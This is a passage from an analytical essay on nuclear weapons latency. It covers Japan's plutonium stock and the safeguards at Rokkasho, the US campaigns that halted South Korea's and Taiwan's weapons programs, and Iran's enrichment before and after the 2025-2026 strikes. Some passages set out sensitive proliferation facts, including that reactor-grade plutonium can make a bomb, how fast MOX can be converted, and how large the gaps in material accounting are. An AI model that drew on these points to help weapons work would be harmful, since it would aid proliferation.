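There are ordinary reasons to persist with a project this late and expensive, though people naturally suspect a hidden motive. The first, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2023), is spent fuel. Most of it sits in cooling pools at the power stations, which have limited room, and the 3,000-tonne pool at Rokkasho is almost full. Aomori took the fuel on the understanding that the company would reprocess it, and could insist on sending it back if the government gave up the plant. Reactors with nowhere to put their spent fuel would eventually have to stop. The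 delays also cost the company little because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains, the utilities pay a reprocessing fee each year whether or not the plant runs, and pass it on to their customers. The official case, in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*, is that recycling saves uranium and reduces the amount and toxicity of the waste.

### Why 1,239 significant quantities are not 1,239 bombs

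The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as one significant quantity. By that measure, the 8.6 tonnes in Japan at the end of 2024 came to about 1,075 significant quantities. A year later the stock in Japan had grown to 9.911 tonnes, or about 1,239 significant quantities.

| Where the plutonium was at the end of 2025 | Main form | Kilograms | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants | MOX powder | 3,781 | 473 |
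| Fuel fabrication plant | MOX powder and unfinished fuel | 3,267 | 408 |
| Fuel fabrication plant | Finished fuel | 640 | 80 |
| Commercial reactors | Fresh fuel | 1,700 | 213 |
| Fast reactors | Fresh fuel | 411 | 51 |
| Research facilities | Research fuel and samples | 113 | 14 |

The whole increase during 2025 came from MOX fuel that a French plant had made for the Takahama power station. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists the import as 32 fuel assemblies containing 1,283 kilograms of plutonium. That adds 160 significant quantities to the count, although nobody in Japan separated any plutonium that year and the total Japan owned stayed the same. The fuel will leave the count again once it has spent some time in a running reactor. Because a fuel delivery alone can change the count this much, the count is a poor guide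 to how soon a country could have a bomb.

The quality of Japan's plutonium would also make a bomb harder to build, though not impossible. About 67 percent of the stock in Japan consists of the isotopes that split most readily, whereas weapons designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 percent plutonium-239. *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi 2025) describes plutonium from ordinary power reactors as not necessarily suitable for military use. But the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a country could make a working bomb from it, even with a fairly simple design, and the United States had tested such a device in 1962.

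Mixing the plutonium with uranium doesn't add much delay either, because chemists can separate the two. The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds also applies to fresh MOX. But Japan would first need a place to turn oxide into metal, a tested explosive design and a warhead that fits a missile or an aircraft, and no public evidence shows that it has any of them.

The size of the stock also would not help Japan build a first bomb any sooner. Twenty bombs at 8 kilograms each would take 160 kilograms, leaving at least nine and a half tonnes unused. A country with 200 kilograms of plutonium and a tested design would be much closer to a bomb than one with ten tonnes and no design.

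### What the safeguards and promises can show

Inspectors begin with material accounting. They compare the amount of plutonium in a plant's records with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". According to the Cabinet Office, the measured amount in 2025 was 3.2 kilograms below the recorded amount at Japan's reprocessing plants and half a kilogram above it at its fuel fabrication plant. The office says such gaps can come from measurement errors and from plutonium that sticks to equipment. The plants were idle, so these small differences don't show how large the gaps would be during normal operation.

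The gaps are larger in a working plant. In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that Tokai's accounts were 206 kilograms of plutonium short over some 25 years of operation, then reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by recalculating how much had gone out with the waste. Accounting for the plutonium at Rokkasho would be harder still. At full capacity the plant would separate about 6.6 tonnes a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which would be 66 kilograms a year at Rokkasho, or about eight significant quantities, so accounting alone could not establish that nobody had taken enough plutonium for a bomb.

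The IAEA and Japan therefore added other checks at Rokkasho, so someone stealing plutonium would have to fool all of these systems at once. Inspectors examined the pipes and tanks during construction, before radiation made them inaccessible. Sensors follow the solution as it moves from tank to tank, cameras and detectors run unattended, and an on-site laboratory analyzes samples without the delay of sending them to Austria. When the plant is processing fuel, inspectors stay on site around the clock.

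All this could reveal a diversion, probably quickly, but could not prevent one. If a Japanese government expelled the inspectors, the plutonium would still be in Japan. Other countries would have some warning, but possibly only the few weeks it takes to make weapon components.

Japan's Additional Protocol, in force since 1999, deals with the separate danger of a secret plant elsewhere. The IAEA first drew its broader conclusion for Japan in 2004, and did so again in June 2026 for the year 2025, having found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity. That is a strong result for a country with so much nuclear industry, but a few physicists doing warhead calculations without nuclear material could easily escape notice.

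The government has published plutonium figures every year since 1994, in more detail than is required under the international guidelines. In 2014 it emerged that recent reports had omitted 640 kilograms of plutonium in MOX fuel that had been loaded into a reactor during a shutdown and never used. The reports have also become less informative, according to Matsukubo in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*. Since the figures for the end of 2022, they have combined the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. This matters little while no plutonium is being moved, but would matter a good deal once Rokkasho was running.

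The reports let outsiders check two promises. One is that Japan will hold no plutonium without a specific purpose. In its *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026), the Japan Atomic Energy Agency lists 3.6 tonnes for research in Joyo, an experimental fast reactor, and forecasts that none will be used through March 2029. Once Joyo is running, it should need about 0.1 tonnes a year, so the agency holds about 36 years' supply. With a stock that large, Japan keeps the promise formally but barely in substance.

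The other promise was to reduce the stock. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission made it in July 2018, two weeks after the agreement with the United States passed its thirtieth year. The stock was then about 47 tonnes. It has since fallen by about 3 tonnes, but power stations used no plutonium in 2024 or 2025, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected no change up to March 2026. In a later planning table, the commission projects that the stock will fall to 43.6 tonnes by March 2028, then rise to 45.0 tonnes a year later with Rokkasho running.

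The operator of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant plans to separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by the year beginning April 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2026). The four reactors now able to burn MOX could together use about 2.1 tonnes a year. Unless more reactors start using MOX or the plant runs below its planned rate, the stock will grow by about a tonne a year. So far, breakdowns and delays at Rokkasho have probably limited the stock more than the pledge has.

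Domestic law is another barrier. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. A government that wanted a bomb would have to break the law or argue in public for changing it, which a parliamentary majority could do. In 2012 parliament added a reference to national security to the act, and the government said this left the peaceful purpose intact. The three non-nuclear principles are only policy, and the present government is reviewing them.

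### Did openness do the reassuring?

Most of Japan's transparency measures came after the United States had decided to trust it, which suggests that transparency did not persuade Washington. The United States gave its thirty-year consent in 1988. Japan's yearly plutonium reports began in 1994, the Additional Protocol took effect in 1999, and the first broader conclusion came in 2004. Japan pledged to reduce the stock only after the thirty years had ended.

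Ordinary safeguards were a condition of American consent, but they do not explain why Washington gave it. The Tokai compromise depended on better monitoring, and American law would not have allowed the 1988 agreement without inspection. However, Japan was already under IAEA inspection in 1977, and Carter's officials still objected to Tokai.

Different audiences have also read the same accounts in opposite ways. In its *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites plutonium figures from Japan's Cabinet Office as evidence that Japan is close to a bomb, which suggests that openness alone does not reassure other governments. South Korea is also hard to reconcile with the theory. It is an American ally with an Additional Protocol and the same broader conclusion from the IAEA, but it has no comparable permission to reprocess.

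The alliance explains more of this acceptance than inspection does. American forces are based in Japan, and the United States promises to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Japan would risk that protection by building nuclear weapons of its own. The alliance also gave President Carter a reason to settle the dispute over the Tokai reprocessing plant, which Japan had already paid for. A long fight would have damaged relations with the most important American partner in Asia, and his government weighed that damage as well as whether Japan could be trusted.

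Japan's electricity supply gives it another reason to keep to the bargain. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan imported about 200 tonnes of enriched uranium in 2025, all from the United States, Britain, France and Sweden. Building a bomb would endanger those supplies. Outsiders can easily understand this dependence without knowing what any Japanese prime minister privately thinks. It would restrain a government much less if that government believed the country was about to be invaded.

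Jacques Hymans argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) that a Japanese government would struggle to redirect the nuclear industry toward weapons even if it wanted to, because so many parties, including governors, utilities and rival agencies, can block changes in nuclear policy. Rokkasho supports his argument, since a country that cannot get a reprocessing plant through a safety review on time would not easily turn the same industry over to a secret weapons program. Public hostility to nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki is another obstacle, though a severe enough crisis could weaken both obstacles.

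These explanations are hard to weigh against each other because all of them have applied at once for fifty years. The most reasonable reading is that the alliance and the fuel trade gave Washington grounds to expect restraint from Japan, and inspection made it likely that Washington would find out if Japan did not show it.

### Is Japan hedging?

Many analysts think Japan has deliberately kept the option of building nuclear weapons. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite 2002) called Japan the most prominent example of nuclear hedging. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff 2013) treats the country's nuclear capability as insurance in case the United States fails to protect it. Analysts who hold this view can cite the 1969 Foreign Ministry paper and statements by politicians. After Fukushima, Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, argued for keeping nuclear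 power partly because it would let Japan make a warhead fairly quickly. He called this ability a tacit deterrent.

Such statements show that some powerful people have valued the option of building nuclear weapons, but not that the government organized its nuclear program around it. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is weak evidence either way, because Japan already has far more plutonium than a first arsenal would need and thousands of kilograms more would add little to a weapons option. A government preserving that option would want a small amount of high-quality plutonium, a team working quietly on warheads and a plan for using both. In 2016, however, Japan shipped 331 kilograms of research plutonium, some of it weapons-grade, to the United States. A government determined to keep the option open probably wouldn't have done this, though it might have given up the plutonium reluctantly under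 American pressure.

Levite returned to the subject with Dalton in 2026, and their stricter test makes Japan look less like a case of deliberate preparation. A threshold state must have four things under this test: an intention to reach the threshold, a program covering everything from fissile material to military operations, a plan to turn the parts into weapons quickly, and an idea of how to use the position for political gain. Japan has the fissile material, and its space rockets would help with delivery. Remarks like Ishiba's suggest that some politicians have thought about the political use. But Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of an active plan, so Japan may well fail their test even if it could build a weapon quickly.

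The disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision. A Japanese government could keep the option to build nuclear weapons for decades without choosing to, because ending reprocessing would anger Aomori, leave the utilities with nowhere to send their spent fuel and give up something that might be useful one day. Officials with different motives could support the same policy. From outside, this would look almost the same as a deliberate hedge, and inspectors counting plutonium could not tell the two apart.

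## South Korea and Taiwan: how the United States stopped two allies' weapons programs

In March 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Nixon had said the previous July that the United States would shield its allies against nuclear powers, but that they should take the main responsibility for defending themselves against anyone else. This became known as the Nixon Doctrine. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, objected strongly, but the 20,000 troops had left by the end of 1971.

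Park, a general who had seized power in 1961, already doubted American protection. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill him at his residence, and South Korean forces stopped them about a kilometer away. Two days later North Korea captured an American intelligence ship, the Pueblo. *The Failed Plan* (Han 2023) describes how Washington refused to retaliate and warned Park not to either. Nixon later opened relations with China without consulting Park. American nuclear weapons were still in South Korea, but Park was no longer confident that an American president would risk a war to protect him.

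### Project 890

Few South Korean records of Park's decisions are available, so most of the evidence is American. The most detailed account is a CIA report from June 1978, which the agency released in 2005. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) analyzes the report. In 1972 one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, began working on a bomb design at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research arm. In December 1974 Park authorized a full design effort. It became part of a secret program called Project 890, which also covered missiles and chemical warheads.

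About fifty people worked on the project's nuclear warhead, and the CIA thought they had made little progress because of infighting and incompetence. More than 250 worked on the missile, a longer-range version of an American anti-aircraft rocket. Nobody had written a study of the arguments for and against having nuclear weapons, or worked out who would control them. The research agencies exaggerated what they could do to get bigger budgets.

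The CIA concluded that in 1974 Park had decided only to acquire the ability to build bombs, not to build them. If so, Project 890 was a case of hedging, though an unusually active one that included warhead design. American officials at the time disagreed about Park's intentions. *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger from two of his senior advisers, reported that the intelligence agencies saw a priority program to develop nuclear weapons. But the State Department's science bureau thought Park might only be preparing an option to use later, and asked how hard Washington could fairly press a country that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

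South Korea needed plutonium for either purpose, and it tried to buy the facilities to produce it from other countries. It negotiated with France for a small reprocessing plant and with Belgium for a laboratory to make MOX fuel. It also wanted Canada to supply power reactors and an NRX, a research reactor well suited to making plutonium. The Canadian power reactors, known as CANDUs, also worried the State Department, because spent fuel is easier to divert from them than from the more common American type.

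### India's test and the American estimates

India's nuclear test of May 18, 1974, made these purchases look much more dangerous. India had taken its plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor of the kind South Korea wanted. Canada suspended talks on the NRX, and American officials began to examine South Korea's purchases more closely.

*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, traces how American officials grew more suspicious of South Korea's intentions. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defense planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. By November Kissinger's staff had heard that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. The staff estimated that South Korea could have nuclear weapons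 by 1980 if it broke international safeguards. In January 1975 the intelligence agencies concluded that it could have nuclear weapons and missiles to deliver them within ten years.

The two American estimates are compatible, because making a first bomb is much quicker than making one that fits on a missile. Park's target of 1977 was never realistic for either kind of bomb. The longer estimate also meant the United States had years to act, and it used diplomacy before South Korea had a plant to make bomb material.

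South Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in April 1975, after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. Park had now promised not to build nuclear weapons, but he could also argue that the treaty entitled him to a reprocessing plant under inspection, which was awkward for Washington.

### The pressure of 1975 and 1976

The State Department began in June 1975 by telling Seoul that the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. Even Lodal and Elliott, the White House staff who handled the matter, called this a "tortured interpretation" in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. South Korea accepted the interpretation in July and gave Canada similar assurances. The French plant would therefore have had almost no fuel it could lawfully process.

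When the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the contract for the plant, the science minister called the plant a "learning tool", and on September 8 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small for weapons. American officials replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, two and a half times the IAEA's "significant quantity". The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating", but on October 23 Lho told Sneider that South Korea had decided to keep the contract.

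Habib and Lord gave Kissinger several options on November 18. Sneider favored asking Park to delay the plant for two or three years while hinting that Washington understood why he might later want nuclear weapons. Habib and Lord thought this would condone the weapons program and might let Park demand concessions whenever the United States wanted to withdraw troops. Another option was to accept the plant under close American supervision, but they worried that American troops might then have to stay indefinitely in exchange for Park's restraint. They thought Park was partly bluffing and recommended more pressure.

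On December 2, 1975, Kissinger decided to increase the pressure on South Korea. About a week later, Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications" if the purchase went ahead, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. South Korean officials asked in response how much nuclear help they would get for canceling. In a December 19 State Department telegram, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, Kissinger told Sneider to go directly to Park if necessary and to avoid detailed talks about assistance until South Korea had agreed to cancel.

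In mid-January the deputy prime minister told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" but needed more time. His main worry, Sneider reported in a telegram that the State Department (1976) passed to its embassy in Ottawa, was the Canadian reactor sale. It had to be signed by January 26, and an American negotiating team was not due in Seoul until January 22. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008), a newspaper account of declassified South Korean files, reports that South Korea postponed the purchase of the French plant indefinitely and signed the Canadian deal on January 26.

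### Who held which lever

| Lever | Who held it | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| $249 million in Export-Import Bank credits for the Kori-2 reactor | The US administration and Congress | The administration warned that it would withdraw its request to Congress |
| Permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel | The United States | It claimed a veto, which South Korea accepted in July 1975 |
| The CANDU reactor sale and control over its spent fuel | Canada | It required treaty ratification and sought assurances that South Korea would not build the plant |
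| The reprocessing plant itself | France and its supplier, Saint-Gobain | They agreed not to hurry the deal and to let South Korea cancel if it covered about $4 million in costs |
| Future nuclear training and technology | The United States | It offered these, but wanted a promise to cancel first |
| American troops and the promise of defense | The US president | Officials warned that the plant could damage the security relationship |

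South Korea was planning many reactors and needed to borrow to build them, so credits from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances purchases of American goods, gave Washington strong leverage. But French companies were also discussing reactor sales with Seoul, and Habib and Lord recognized that a second supplier would weaken the American threat. The United States therefore needed French and Canadian cooperation. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Kissinger later agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

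It is less clear how far the Americans threatened the alliance itself. Habib and Lord wrote that their plan did not include threats to the political and security relationship, but the talking points they attached included a warning that South Korean plutonium production "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". The December telegram also told Sneider to ask whether South Korea would put the two countries' shared interests at risk. Officials could describe these statements as predictions about how Congress would react, but Park had good reason to take them as threats.

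American warnings apparently became blunter during 1976. Hayes and colleagues report that American officials told Park's senior officials directly that the program endangered the alliance. The journalist Don Oberdorfer writes in *The Two Koreas* that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart in May that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. South Korea had already given up the French plant in January, so Rumsfeld's warning cannot explain that decision, but it may well have affected what Park did later that year.

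### What South Korea gave up, and what continued

South Korea gave up the French plant, the Belgian laboratory and the Canadian research reactor. In December 1976 Park also suspended Project 890. In return he got the Canadian power reactor, continued American support for Kori-2, and an offer of help with activities such as making ordinary reactor fuel. Both power reactors began commercial operation in 1983. Park had most wanted a promise that American troops would stay in South Korea permanently, but the United States did not give one.

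A month after the suspension, Jimmy Carter became president and ordered plans to withdraw American ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea, a much larger withdrawal than the one that had alarmed Park in 1970. In May 1977 South Korean officials and newspapers began talking openly about a nuclear option, which the CIA interpreted partly as an attempt to make Carter reconsider. Park let the missile engineers resume work in September, and they began test flights in April 1978.

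The nuclear warhead team did not restart its work. Its members had moved to conventional explosives, and some of that work would have been useful if the nuclear program resumed. In June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon, stockpiling bomb material or trying to acquire an enrichment or reprocessing plant. But many planners still thought the country might need its own nuclear weapons one day, and the CIA described the remaining research as a way of keeping the option open.

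Carter abandoned most of the troop withdrawal in 1979, after about 1,500 soldiers had left. Park's intelligence chief assassinated him that October. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who then took power, badly needed American recognition, and President Reagan was willing to give it. In 1980 and 1981 Chun closed what remained of the nuclear and missile programs, shrank the nuclear research institute and removed "atomic" from its name.

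### Taiwan

Taiwan came closer to a bomb than South Korea did, and its program lasted longer. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, prompted Chiang Kai-shek's government to start planning a bomb. The military created a weapons research institute that gave rise to the nominally civilian Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. In 1969 Taiwan bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, similar to the one South Korea failed to get after India's test. The reactor started operating in 1973 and could make enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year.

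Taiwan still had to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. The United States opposed its attempts to buy a reprocessing plant in Europe, and Habib and Lord noted that France had blocked one such deal for its own diplomatic and strategic reasons. Taiwan's scientists therefore built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, after American officials and international inspectors became suspicious, Washington demanded that this work stop. Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, promised in September that Taiwan would not reprocess. American experts went to check the following year, and Taiwan dismantled the laboratory and temporarily shut down the reactor.

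Taiwan continued the program despite its promise. In 1978 the Carter administration intervened again, over research that could have led to enrichment. On January 1, 1979, the United States transferred diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and its defense treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. Park had feared that South Korea would be abandoned in this way. Taiwan's scientists kept working quietly through the 1980s on warhead design and plutonium separation. In a 2018 book reconstructing the program, David Albright and Andrea Stricker describe its aim as nuclear weapons "on demand", meaning that Taiwan could build them at short notice if its leaders decided to.

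The United States learned about this from Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the nuclear institute. The CIA had recruited him earlier in the decade, and in January 1988 it helped him and his family leave for the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died a few days later, on January 13. American officials pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the research reactor permanently and end work on separating plutonium. Lee agreed, and the Americans checked that Taiwan had complied.

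Supplier pressure had been less effective against Taiwan than against South Korea because Taiwan already had a suitable reactor and could build small reprocessing facilities on its own. International inspections were not enough either, since much of the remaining work was research that used little or no nuclear material. Washington needed someone inside the program to tell it what the scientists were doing. It also needed Taiwan's government to comply, which the government could not easily refuse to do because Taiwan still bought its most important weapons from the United States and, in the mid-1980s, got around half of its electricity from reactors running on imported fuel.

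### Why the pressure worked

Many scholars think the threat of abandonment stopped South Korea's weapons program. Mitchell Reiss wrote in 1988 that the United States would have threatened to end military support, and Seung-Young Kim reached a similar conclusion in 2001. Gene Gerzhoy later developed a general theory of "alliance coercion", in which a patron combines a threat to abandon an ally with a promise to protect it if it gives up nuclear weapons.

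A threat of abandonment can end a weapons program that fear of abandonment started, because the ally would lose its protection long before it had a bomb. If South Korea had defied Washington in 1976, it might have faced North Korea for several years without American troops or nuclear weapons of its own. The same threat would be less effective against an ally that could build a bomb in a few weeks, so a patron has a strong reason to stop an ally's program early.

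Others give more credit to reassurance. Lyong Choi argued that Park used the program as a bargaining chip and gave it up in return for continued American military support. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* likewise describes Park's government as willing to stop "for a price". Hayes and colleagues point to an August 1975 meeting at which Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discussed South Korea's defense with Park, and to the American response when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border in August 1976. Washington sent warships and flew bombers close enough for North Korean radar to detect them.

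The dates only partly fit this explanation. After Schlesinger's visit, South Korea twice refused to cancel the French plant, then canceled it seven months before the killings at the border. Reassurance may help explain why Park suspended Project 890 that December, but Carter's withdrawal plan then removed much of it. If reassurance had been the main restraint on Park, he would probably have restarted the warhead work in 1977, but the CIA found no sign that he did.

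Han argues instead that Washington succeeded by offering cooperation on nuclear energy while denying South Korea the technology it needed for a bomb. He criticizes Reiss and Kim for relying on interviews and secondary sources, and he thinks Choi showed only that American promises and South Korean restraint came at about the same time. The documents from December and January support Han on the cancellation of the plant. South Korean officials asked about nuclear assistance, and their most urgent concern was a deadline for buying a reactor. But the military kept Project 890 going for another eleven months, so the energy bargain did not by itself end the weapons program.

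Sanctions are also hard to separate from the other pressure the United States applied. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions work best as a threat against countries that depend on the United States, and that studies of imposed sanctions miss the cases where the threat was enough. South Korea is one such case, since Washington never had to withdraw the Kori-2 credits. Taiwan supports his emphasis on dependence, because it had lost its American defense treaty by 1980, yet the United States could still make it close its reactor eight years later.

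The most convincing explanation for South Korea is that Washington and its partners first denied Park a source of plutonium, and he then had little reason to endanger the alliance for a struggling design team. The CIA reported that the team's poor results and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb made him more willing to suspend the program. A more competent program might have been harder to stop. South Korea also gained rather little from using the program to bargain, which is consistent with Volpe's view that a country far from producing bomb material has limited leverage.

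### Why Japan was different

South Korean officials complained about unequal treatment throughout the negotiations. Lho pointed out that Japan was building a much larger reprocessing plant and had not even joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials answered that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing looked more promising, and had a far bigger nuclear industry. Sneider added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the heavily armed border zone between the two Koreas.

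The argument about location rested partly on how other countries would react. Lodal and Elliott warned that North Korea would ask its allies for a similar capability, that China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory, and that a South Korean program could push Japan toward building a bomb. Reprocessing in Taiwan would have been at least as provocative to China, which claims the island. Japan also had dangerous neighbors, but unlike South Korea and Taiwan, it was not in an unfinished civil war with any of them.

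Washington also had evidence of weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, but none of a comparable program in Japan. This difference mattered more than the quality of the inspections. When a South Korean official offered to open the French plant to American inspectors in 1975, Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the problem was having a plutonium plant in the country at all.

Timing and bargaining power also helped Japan. It had almost finished the Tokai plant when Carter objected, and it could pay for its own nuclear industry. South Korea had only a contract for its plant, which it could cancel for a few million dollars, and it needed American credits for its next reactor. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from trust and how much from South Korea being easier to stop.

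### South Korea's later record

In the Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, which took effect in February 1992, both Koreas promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the agreement. South Korea built no such plants, but in August 2004 it told the IAEA about experiments it should have reported earlier. In 1982 scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium, and in 2000 others had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent.

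These amounts were far too small for a weapon, and the government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA called the failure to report the work a matter of serious concern, but it found no sign that the experiments had continued, and its board did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. According to NBC News' *Official*, a report from the time, the State Department criticized the enrichment work but praised South Korea for cooperating with inspectors. The plutonium experiment is historically more awkward because it came only about a year after Chun had supposedly closed the weapons program.

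South Korea has since tried to obtain through negotiation the nuclear fuel technology it could not buy in the 1970s. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, which runs until 2035, replaced a more one-sided agreement from 1974. According to *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park Robyug, 2025), the new agreement lets South Korea send spent fuel overseas for reprocessing and recognizes its research on pyroprocessing, a method that treats spent fuel in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. South Korea would still need American agreement to enrich uranium, even to less than 20 percent.

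The American position changed in late 2025. President Trump met President Lee Jae-myung in South Korea on October 29 and afterward announced that Seoul could build a nuclear-powered submarine. In a joint statement on November 14, the United States approved South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines and supported a "process" leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The statement also covered trade and South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States. South Korea, which had needed American credit to build a reactor in the 1970s, was now offering money that Washington wanted.

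The statement left the hardest questions for later talks. Trump said the submarine would be built in Philadelphia, while South Korean officials expected to build it at home. The two governments also had to find a source of fuel and a legal basis for using it, since the 2015 agreement covers only peaceful uses. Submarine reactors also complicate inspections, because standard IAEA agreements let a country withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards while it is powering a warship, once the country has made an arrangement with the agency.

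An enrichment plant would change South Korea's position more than a submarine running on imported fuel would. Burr cites a South Korean newspaper's 2016 estimate that a first weapon would take about 18 months, including six to produce the material. Fuhrmann thinks South Korea currently lacks the ability to make enough material for a bomb. A commercial plant, even under inspection, would give it that ability and make it much more like Japan.

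## Iran: a threshold state that was attacked

Unlike South Korea, Iran had large enrichment plants. Three were running in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them. Iranian officials had said for years that the ability to build a bomb would protect the country, so the attack is the clearest recent test of that claim.

### How Iran reached the threshold

In 2005 the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbors would "draw the proper conclusion" and see that attacking it would be foolhardy. Fuhrmann also quotes a former Iranian nuclear negotiator who called the enrichment program a "virtual deterrent" in 2012. According to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, this was Iran's doctrine for decades. Its leaders thought that being close to a bomb would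 deter attack without the drawbacks of building one.

The IAEA and Western governments say Iran ran an organized nuclear weapons program until 2003. Some of the program's documents later reached the IAEA, and Israeli intelligence seized others, according to Defense Priorities, an American think tank. Foreign governments therefore had evidence of weapons work in Iran, which they have never had for Japan.

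After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gradually broke the deal's limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 percent. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, suggests that Tehran wanted to push Washington into returning to the deal or offering a new one. If so, Iran was using its latency as a bargaining chip as well as a deterrent.

By June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. He had also pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to such levels.

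The agency could give such a precise figure because its inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants. But Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, removed IAEA cameras in 2022 and barred several of the most experienced inspectors in 2023. After that, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made or where it kept them all. Levite and Dalton note that by continuing to measure the stock, the IAEA unintentionally helped make Iran's claim to be near a bomb believable.

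Iranian officials also advertised their progress. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared a nuclear weapon to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. This was partly a boast, since American officials thought Iran still had much work to do on a weapon. A country that wants to deter others by being close to a bomb has a reason to sound closer than it is, but a rival considering an attack may believe it.

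### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel had already spent two decades trying to slow the program with assassinations, cyberattacks and sabotage. The Week's *The bomb, the fear and the brink* (2026) judges that campaign a strategic failure.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel attacked that morning, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. Over twelve days, Israel bombed nuclear sites and air defenses and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22, American bombers struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, a plant built deep inside a mountain. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran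 at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

The second war, which Washington called Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. By the end of 2025 Israel had apparently persuaded the United States that Iran's efforts to rebuild its missile force and nuclear sites justified another attack. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) lists the other targets as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, airfields, and missile and drone launch sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that this war damaged nuclear facilities too, but the attackers were now mainly trying to break the government and its conventional forces. Iran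 responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil.

A memorandum in June 2026 ended most of the fighting. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). On June 22 Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails 'good foundation' for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026). The two countries exchanged further attacks before agreeing to stop again. They missed the sixty-day deadline they had set for settling the nuclear question.

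### What the inspectors can account for

Vance's announcement had little effect. In the three months before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which the attacks had not damaged.

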